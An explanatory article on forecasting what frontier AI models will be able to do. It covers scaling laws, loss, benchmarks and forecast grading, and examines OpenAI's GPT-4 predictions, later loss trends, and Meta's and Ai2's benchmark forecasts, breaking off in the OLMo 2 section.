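# Predicting what frontier AI models will be able to do: the forecasts and the outcomes

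## What it means to predict a model's capability in advance

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, such as what share of a set of programming problems it will solve, or by what year some model will win gold at a mathematics olympiad. Most of these forecasts are about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Developers commit large sums to training these models before they have anything to test, and governments write rules for systems that do not exist yet. Since 2021, developers, statisticians, professional forecasters and company leaders have published capability forecasts, and many can now be checked against what happened.

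The models are large language models, which developers build in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A reasoning model is one that reinforcement learning has trained to work through long chains of steps before answering.

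### Compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) also uses this estimate. A model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. If that is a developer's largest test model and the planned model will use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the extrapolation distance is the ratio of the two, 1,000.

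Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. This is 1.39 if the probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. The overall loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a large test text, and lower is better. Losses are comparable only on the same text, and splitting that text into tokens differently can also change them.

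Loss is attractive to forecasters because it falls smoothly as training compute grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this trend. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If c is subtracted from the loss and the result is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which forecasters can extend to larger training runs.

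In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress.

### Why a lower loss does not identify the tasks

OpenAI put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose from roughly 37% to 40%. OpenAI reported that the score on a simulated bar exam rose from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth between the same two models. That improvement could not be inferred from the three-point gain in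 next-token probability alone. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said of the whole series of OpenAI's losses that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Averaging is part of the trouble, because most tokens in a text are easy and the few that depend on getting a proof step right barely affect the mean. But Schaeffer and colleagues, who tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five model families, found a difficulty that averaging doesn't explain. On a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. A multiple-choice score, though, depends on the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options, and the correlation between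 compute and that share exceeded 0.75 for only 40%. Converting the shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation with compute further.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% and the same wrong answer 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the wrong answers' probabilities too, which a scaling law for loss does not predict.

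Post-training adds another gap between loss and capability, because pretraining loss is measured before it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, about half the yearly gain of the best open models. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a perfect forecast of loss would still miss much of the progress users notice.

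### Benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasters who want to predict something closer to useful work use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For some benchmarks the score is accuracy, and for others it is a pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers to a problem that are correct. Seven benchmarks recur in the cases that follow.

| Benchmark | Tasks and scoring |
|---|---|
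| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description; automatic tests check the code |
| MATH | 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, marked on the final answer |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects |
| FrontierMath | A few hundred original problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, with answers a computer can check |
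| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by engineers; the repaired software must pass the project's tests |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each solved by recovering a hidden string |
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning research tasks, scored against human experts given the same problems |

A benchmark score depends on more than the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it as a function of the model, the version of the benchmark, the prompts and tools, the computation allowed while answering (test-time compute), and the judge who marks the result. Using prompts, tools and extra computation to get the best performance from a model is called elicitation. Two honest testers can report quite different scores for the same model, so a forecast of "70% on benchmark X" is incomplete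 unless it specifies the test conditions.

Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models approach the maximum score, and the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. Forecasts over longer periods need a measure with no maximum score.

The best-known candidate is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long the tasks take a person; the model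 may finish in minutes, and it fails half the tasks of that length.

Even this measure changed while forecasters were using it. Costa compared seven models that METR had scored on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tasks, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. That estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on only seven models. Still, anyone who made a forecast on the old version and checked it on the new one would be measuring the change between versions as well as the forecast's accuracy.

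### Three ways of forecasting

A developer can forecast a large model's performance by training a series of small models on the same recipe, fitting a scaling law to their losses or scores, and extending the curve to the large model's compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and coding pass rate this way. The method is well controlled because very little differs between the runs except scale. However, it cannot forecast performance on a task where every small model scores zero, because there is no curve to extend. Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because they have neither the recipe nor the runs.

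Outsiders can extend trends across released models. Ideally they would plot capability against training compute, but the companies mostly don't publish that figure. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Only seven of the 62 models examined had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. So forecasters usually plot scores against release dates. The date stands in for compute, data, algorithms, post-training and money, and forecasters assume that their combined effect will keep growing at its past rate.

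Trends don't always continue. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a forecast that extended the earlier line would have been far off. The choice of where the fitted data starts can matter as much as a real change of pace. METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the recent models alone suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months. From a one-hour horizon, the slower rate gives a little over three hours after a year, and the faster rate gives more than ten.

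The trend also depends on how capability is measured. Epoch AI fitted trends to several measures and found that progress had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on all but one. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, where a single straight line fitted best.

The remaining method is human judgement. The judges may be a crowd on a forecasting platform, a sample of AI researchers, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on past questions. Organisers collect a number or a full probability distribution from each person and combine them, often by taking the median. In a 2021 contest, professional forecasters gave distributions for future scores on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters can start from trend lines and adjust for factors that the lines leave out, such as a new training method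 or the chance that nobody will run the test. However, readers can rarely reconstruct how forecasters reached their number, and a crowd that has read the same articles can overlook the same things.

### Grading a forecast

The simplest way to grade a forecast is to measure the distance between its point estimate, usually the median, and the outcome. This ignores how sure the forecaster was. Suppose the best score on some benchmark is 30%, and two people forecast what it will be in a year. Ana's median is 60%, with a 90% interval from 57% to 63%. Ben's median is 55%, with a 90% interval from 35% to 75%. The outcome is 66%.

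Ana's median is closer to the outcome, six points off against Ben's eleven, but Ben gave the outcome far more probability. If both distributions are bell curves, he gave about 2% to the one-point band around 66%, and she gave about 0.1%. A result of 66% is unremarkable in Ben's distribution, at about the 82nd percentile. In Ana's it lies beyond the 99.9th percentile, and a result at least that high should happen about once in two thousand tries. Ana estimated the size of the rise better but was far too confident. Ben's forecast would have been more useful to somebody who had to prepare for the range of likely results.

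A well-calibrated forecaster should see about one outcome in ten fall outside their 90% intervals, so a single miss does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. A long record is better evidence, provided that the questions are independent. Ten benchmark forecasts that come due on the same day can all fail because of a single new training method, in which case they should count as closer to one miss than to ten.

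For yes-or-no questions, graders score the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 20% to an event that then occurred scores 0.64, while one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Under it, a forecaster who gave 1% to something that happened gets nearly three times the penalty of one who gave 20%. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

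### Forecasts, backtests and curves drawn afterwards

These grades mean little unless the forecaster committed to the number beforehand. A registered forecast is one recorded before anyone could know the outcome, on a question specific enough that an outsider could determine the answer. OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's coding performance before training finished.

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data that the method was not fitted to. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) backtests AI forecasters by setting questions at past dates and limiting the agents' searches to material published before then. Backtests are quick and allow hundreds of trials, while real forecasting allows only a handful. Their weakness is that the person who designs them knows what happened. A researcher in 2026 who tests a method on 2024 data knows that reasoning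 models were coming, and may unintentionally favor a formula whose curve bends in the right place.

A fit shown only after the result is known is weaker evidence still, because the analyst can choose the formula, the models to include and the measure to plot after seeing the result. The curve may describe past results well, but it has not yet been tested on a result the analyst didn't already know.

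Companies can still report forecasts selectively even if they register them in advance. A company that forecasts twenty benchmark scores can publish only the three forecasts that came out well, and it has little reason to write about the failures. Readers then see only successes and cannot tell how many forecasts the company made. Companies can also report the benchmark scores themselves selectively. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable to the developer. There are few similar safeguards for forecasts. The closest are contests and public forecasting platforms, which fix the questions in advance and keep failed forecasts public.

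## GPT-4: loss and coding pass rate predicted from smaller runs

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report that describes forecasts of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code and its pass rate on the coding benchmark HumanEval. OpenAI made both forecasts by extending curves fitted to far smaller models. The results were close to the curves, with one exception.

GPT-4's training run was too large for OpenAI to tune the settings extensively on the model itself, so the company developed infrastructure and optimization methods that behaved predictably across a wide range of scales. It compared the final run with the forecasts to gain confidence in the training. If the loss had finished well above the forecast, engineers would have had reason to look for a fault.

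### The loss forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with the same methodology and at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It measured each model's loss on a dataset drawn from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, and fitted the scaling law L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is loss and C is training compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run, and reported that the fitted curve predicted the final loss with high accuracy.

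The shape of the curve matters a great deal when extrapolating this far. With invented values of a = 0.4, b = −0.05 and c = 0.5, and GPT-4's compute set to 1, the loss is 1.21 at C = 0.00001 and 1.13 at C = 0.0001, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 0.08. A forecaster who expected the same drop from every further tenfold increase would predict a loss of 0.82 for GPT-4. The formula gives 0.90, because each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the loss above c, so the drops get smaller. A forecaster who left out c, or estimated it badly, could fit the small models well and still predict the wrong loss for GPT-4.

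OpenAI plotted the result as a point beside a dotted line showing the forecast. It gave no uncertainty range, so readers can see that the forecast was close but cannot tell how confident OpenAI was beforehand. OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome on the same day, seven months after August 2022, when it says GPT-4 finished training.

### The pass-rate forecast

For HumanEval, OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training started. OpenAI fitted the formula

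−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants, C is training compute, and E is the average over a chosen group of problems. The steps are to estimate each model's pass rate on each problem by sampling many answers, take the natural logarithm of each rate, average the logarithms over the group, and reverse the sign. The resulting number is large for a weak model and approaches zero as the pass rates approach 100%.

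Here is an invented example with α = 0.5, k = 0.15 and GPT-4's compute again set to 1. The last column gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is the average logarithm converted back into a percentage.

| Training compute | −E[log(pass rate)] | Geometric-mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.99 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 1 (GPT-4) | 0.50 | 61% |

A forecaster has only the first two rows. Between them, compute rises tenfold and the middle column falls by a factor of 1.41, which fixes k at 0.15. Reaching GPT-4 takes three more tenfold increases in compute. The second row's value is also 1.41, and dividing it by the factor of 1.41 three times gives 0.50, which corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of about 61%.

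Small measurement errors grow when the fitted line is extended to GPT-4. If the forecaster had measured 26% for the second model instead of 24%, the line would be steeper and the forecast for GPT-4 would be 66%. An error of about two points in the measurement would change the forecast by five points. A real fit reduces this problem by using more than two models, but measurement errors still matter, which is why so many samples are taken from each model.

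The geometric mean also differs from the score that benchmark tables report. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%. In OpenAI's table of benchmark results, GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The formula does not give that 67.0% directly, because converting a geometric mean to an ordinary average also requires knowing how pass rates vary across problems.

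### Why averaging the logarithm gives a smooth curve

A single wrong token can break a program. A model's chance of writing a particular correct solution is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. Suppose the solution is 200 tokens long and three successive models have an average loss on those tokens of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. Their chances of producing it are 1.8%, 13.5% and 37%. On a chart of pass rates, the second model seems to have acquired a skill that the first one lacked. The negative logarithms of these chances are 4, 2 and 1, which halve each time, as the loss does.

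Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turn this into a derivation. They start from the usual scaling law, in which the loss on each token falls as a power of model size toward some minimum. They assume that one correct answer is much more probable than the others, that the minimum loss on its tokens is close to zero, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. The losses then add up to a single power law, so the negative logarithm of the pass rate follows one too. The assumptions are rough, since most programming problems have many correct solutions and some tokens are much harder than others. But the derivation explains the form of OpenAI's formula and where it might fail.

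Averaging over a couple of dozen problems also gives a steadier curve than tracking a single one. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual HumanEval problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

However, the logarithm gives an improvement from 1% to 2% the same weight as one from 40% to 80%, so the average depends heavily on the problems that models almost never solve. Pass rates on these problems take the most samples to measure. If a model has never solved a problem, its estimated pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined.

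### What OpenAI left out

Because of that last difficulty, OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once within a large budget of samples, and excluded the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of HumanEval. It hypothesized that the power law holds for every problem in the benchmark, but the excluded problems could have provided the most severe test of that hypothesis. A forecast would also have been most useful for those problems, because small models' results already showed that GPT-4 would do better on problems they could sometimes solve but gave much less evidence about problems they never solved.

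OpenAI sorted the remaining 149 problems into six buckets by how well the smaller models had done on them, and fitted a curve to each bucket. It published a chart only for the third-easiest bucket, and wrote that the predictions for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI did not explain the shortfall, but there are at least two plausible causes. First, the pass-rate formula has no equivalent of the constant c, so the predicted pass rate always approaches 100% as compute grows. If a few problems have an ambiguous description or a faulty test, GPT-4 will keep failing them however capable it is, and those failures matter most in a bucket where everything else is nearly solved. Second, the sorting could have inflated the prediction. Some problems will have been put in the easiest bucket because small models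 happened to do unusually well on them, and a curve fitted to those results will overestimate the pass rate.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because they cannot repeat the fit. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. The charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the text omits the fitted constants and the pass rates for each problem. OpenAI also did not say how many other benchmarks it had tried to forecast. It acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

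The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance on short, automatically checked programming problems that much smaller models trained with the same recipe could sometimes solve. The prediction is still impressive because it extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. The obvious next step was to attempt a similar prediction publicly.

### A replication with smaller models

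Hu and colleagues did so with two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the curves to all but the largest model in each series, then predicted the performance of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers' main innovation was PassUntil, a method for measuring very low pass rates. A tester who draws a fixed 100 answers per problem will usually record zero for a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. PassUntil keeps drawing answers until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000, then divides the number of passes by the number of answers drawn. Sampling stops almost at once on easy problems, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones. With this method, the researchers detected pass rates of around one in 100,000 and found that small models that seem to have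 no ability at a task are often improving steadily.

They made each forecast in two ways. The simpler was to average the pass rates over the whole benchmark and fit one curve. The other was to fit a separate curve to each problem and combine the predictions, because a single curve fits poorly when easy problems reach 100% while hard ones have barely begun to improve. For problems with too few passes to fit a curve, they predicted the model's loss on a reference solution and converted it into a pass rate, using the relationship they had observed on easier problems.

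| Task and model series | Actual pass rate | One curve for the whole set | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.2608% | 0.2381% (9% too low) | 0.3112% (19% too high) |

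The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract is the best of the eight results. Judging by the other rows, an error that small on a 6% pass rate is partly luck. Fitting each problem separately improved the forecast on three of the four tasks but made it worse on Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a string of emojis.

Hu and colleagues also extrapolated over a much shorter distance than OpenAI. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and their 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 1,000. The replication therefore confirms that log pass rates follow a power law within a series of small models, and that researchers outside OpenAI can fit it. The evidence that the fit holds over a thousandfold extrapolation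 still comes only from OpenAI.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow the power law. They tested eight tasks that require a model to learn an artificial pattern from a few examples, such as an unusual way of writing dates. On five of them, performance rose faster than a power law, so a power-law curve fitted to the small models would have underestimated the large model's performance. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples.

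Hu and colleagues prove that if a model must get several steps right to complete a task, and each step follows its own power law, overall progress is quick while the easy steps improve and then slows to the pace of the hardest step. This contradicts a common explanation for sudden improvement, which attributes it to the need to get every step right. They suggest that sudden improvement may instead occur because a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task. A crude mechanism produces most of the successes in small models, while a better one improves faster with scale and takes over later. Curves of this kind fitted the five tasks more closely, although they call their test of this idea superficial. If they are right, forecasting large models from small ones is harder, because the fit would mostly measure a mechanism that matters little in the large model.

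PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing among four options passes a quarter of the time. Forecasting those scores requires a different method, which developers later tried with Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

### An outsider's forecast from public information

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an independent forecaster published predictions based only on public information. GPT-4 had finished training by then, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knew the results.

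The forecaster guessed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 chips for one to six months, and estimated training compute at 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The forecaster then used published scaling laws to convert this into a loss of 1.87 on general text. Scores of earlier models such as GPT-3 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU rose roughly in a straight line as loss fell. Extending the line to 1.87 gave a forecast of 79.4% for GPT-4. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and the record was 75.2%.

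GPT-4 scored 86.4%. In a retrospective, the forecaster put the error at 8.1% and called the prediction fairly accurate. A reader objected that the score was nearing its maximum, so it made more sense to compare the shares of wrong answers. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it actually got wrong. The reader's measure is better here because a difference of a few points near the top of a benchmark can mean a large difference in reliability, which a percentage error on the score hides.

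The forecaster's compute figure may explain part of the miss. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the forecaster's guess. A higher compute figure would have lowered the predicted loss and raised the predicted score, but not necessarily brought that score closer to the actual result.

The line relating loss to MMLU score was also very steep. When the forecaster used it to work back from the actual score of 86.4%, it gave a loss of 1.85 instead of 1.87. An error of about 1% in the loss would have been excellent by the standards of scaling laws, but it was enough to move the predicted MMLU score, which was what people cared about, by seven points.

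Nobody could check the loss prediction, because OpenAI had reported loss on its private code and the forecast was for general text. The forecaster tried to compare them anyway in the retrospective, but converted the units incorrectly, turning the roughly 1.2 bits per word read off OpenAI's chart into 1.73 in natural-logarithm units instead of 0.83.

The other predictions had mixed results. The forecaster expected GPT-4 to handle only text, but it also accepts images. The guess that it could take in 8,192 tokens at once was right for one version, but another could take in 32,768. The forecaster concluded that scaling laws can predict general performance over the short term, but expected forecasts more than five years ahead to be much harder and perhaps impossible.

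### The predictions OpenAI planned to register

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register performance predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same. A series of these predictions from the same company, covering one model after another, would have let readers see how often the method failed and on which tasks.

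OpenAI does not appear to have published a registered benchmark prediction for any later model, though it may have continued the practice internally. Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, reported that the GPT-4.5 team relied mainly on loss and perplexity rather than benchmarks. The team reasoned that a model which predicts unseen data well has found structure in it, and that even a small improvement in loss can produce a large change in behavior. If so, OpenAI kept the part of the GPT-4 exercise that had worked most smoothly, predicting loss, but did not publicly continue predicting benchmark results, which outsiders would have found easier to interpret.

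The closest thing to a successor came in November 2026, in the post where Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Unlike the HumanEval forecast for GPT-4, which had a benchmark, a formula and a number that could have turned out wrong, this prediction does not specify a task or a score. Nobody will be able to grade it, because almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it.

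### Loss on OpenAI's code, 2022 to 2026

The new record covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward, all measured on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI may have used different code for its original forecast, so the GPT-4 loss of about 0.91 in the new record is not a reliable check on that forecast.

Loss changed very little for most of the period. Don't Worry About the Vase observed that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but the gains came mostly from post-training and the change to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in an analysis for METR that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

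The model with the groundbreaking mathematics is 0.15 below GPT-4. A fall of that size takes almost seven years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year and a little under one year at the later rate of 0.156 a year.

A scaling law with fixed constants would predict the opposite. In the invented example above, the tenfold increase in compute after GPT-4 lowers the loss by 0.043, the next by 0.039 and the one after that by 0.035. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the yearly improvement should slowly shrink. It could grow sevenfold only if compute started to rise much faster or the constants changed. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so readers can't tell from it which of these happened. Raschka said he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the 2026 models lie further along the old curve or on a new, lower one.

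Some of the change could come from the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer (the scheme for splitting text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them could have hidden real improvement in the flat years, but it would not by itself explain a steep fall in 2026, long after the switch. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape of the curve might be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small. The blog expresses doubt that this explains the acceleration.

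Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud falls at the bend in METR's line. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements together, and then used the computing capacity it had built up for several larger runs in quick succession. The timing fits, since gw puts Spud and GPT-6.2 five to six months apart, and outside estimates are that a very large run takes three to four months. gw presents this as the default explanation that others need to beat, not as a certainty, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

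If gw is right, loss should go back to falling more slowly once the backlog is used up. If research itself has become faster, for instance because AI now does part of it, loss may keep falling at the current rate or faster. Going from 0.76 to the middle of the range that OpenAI calls transformative would take between five and six months at the 2026 rate and more than three years at the earlier rate.

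Both accounts involve a change in how OpenAI trains its models, and such changes can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured this by training small models on every combination of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. They estimate that better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one two-millionth of the estimate for GPT-4, so the exact factors may not hold at the frontier. Even so, a developer who improves the data after fitting a scaling law has to fit it again.

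Patel and Han's experiment also raises a doubt about OpenAI's chart. They compared their models on benchmarks because loss on one fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. OpenAI's test text is all code, and Raschka says developers are still adjusting the share of code in their training data. A different mix of training data could therefore explain part of the fall in loss in 2026, but hardly all of it, given the same models' results in mathematics.

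### The dispute over loss as a limit

OpenAI published the record as part of a proposal. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each company commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a stated milestone. In December 2026 Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and his objections to such a limit.

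The central objection is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which produced much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI concedes in its post the related point that letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its perplexity.

Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarizing the argument, notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while they wait, and the next permitted run might then produce a sudden drop in loss. This would be much like the drop gw describes at OpenAI, except that a safety rule would have caused the backlog of improvements.

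Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit, but not to forecasting with it. The disagreement still matters for forecasters because it concerns how much of a model's capability a correct prediction of loss would capture. From 2023 to 2025, it would have captured very little. A perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's pretraining loss, made on the day GPT-4 came out, would have suggested almost no progress in three years.

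The GPT-4 forecast and the 2026 acceleration do not conflict on whether loss is the predictable quantity. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss knowing the run's compute and recipe. The 2026 acceleration is a faster fall in loss over time, across models whose compute and recipes both changed. OpenAI may well have predicted the loss of each 2026 model accurately before training it. But a forecaster who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have underestimated the pace of the next year's fall by a factor of about seven, because the trend depended on decisions and research results inside OpenAI that no scaling law describes.

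## Llama 3 and OLMo 2: benchmark accuracy predicted from small runs

When Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, it described a method for forecasting scores on multiple-choice benchmarks and showed that the method had worked on one of them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' data and code, then tried a similar method on its OLMo 2 models. Ai2 reported the errors for eight benchmarks, and about half of the forecasts were very good.

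Both developers first predicted the large model's loss on the correct answers, then used that loss to predict the share of questions the model would get right.

### Meta's forecast for Llama 3 405B

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To choose the size, Meta first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, according to its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At each budget, it tried several sizes and estimated which one gave the lowest loss. The benchmark forecast used only the best-sized model at each budget.

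The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta measured each small model's loss on the correct answers, adjusted for their length, a kind of measure Ai2 calls the task loss. Meta then fitted a straight line relating this loss to the logarithm of training compute and extended the line from 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta converted task loss into accuracy by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs steeply as the loss falls through a middle range, and levels off near its maximum. The small models alone covered only the lower part of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models to this second fit. The largest Llama 2 model had used roughly 76 times as much compute as the largest test run and about a fiftieth as much as Llama 3 405B, so Meta extrapolated the accuracy curve over a much shorter distance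 than the loss line.

Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly below the model's final accuracy. It describes the extrapolation as covering four orders of magnitude, but the two compute figures differ by a factor of 3,800, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude. That is still unusually far for a benchmark forecast.

Llama 2's tokenizer and training data were different from Llama 3's. By putting both families on one curve, Meta assumed that two models with the same task loss would have about the same accuracy, even if they were trained on different text. That assumption is not generally safe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn from small training runs, cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Meta's curve worked despite the change of data, but with only one benchmark, this could be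 partly luck.

Meta published a forecast only for ARC Challenge, and released it together with the result. It also used a similar method to compare candidate mixes of training data, so it must have made other forecasts that readers cannot check.

### The OLMo 2 model ladder

Ai2 gave outsiders much more to examine. Its paper *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicted the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The predictions were based on a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix. These came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained at four lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter.

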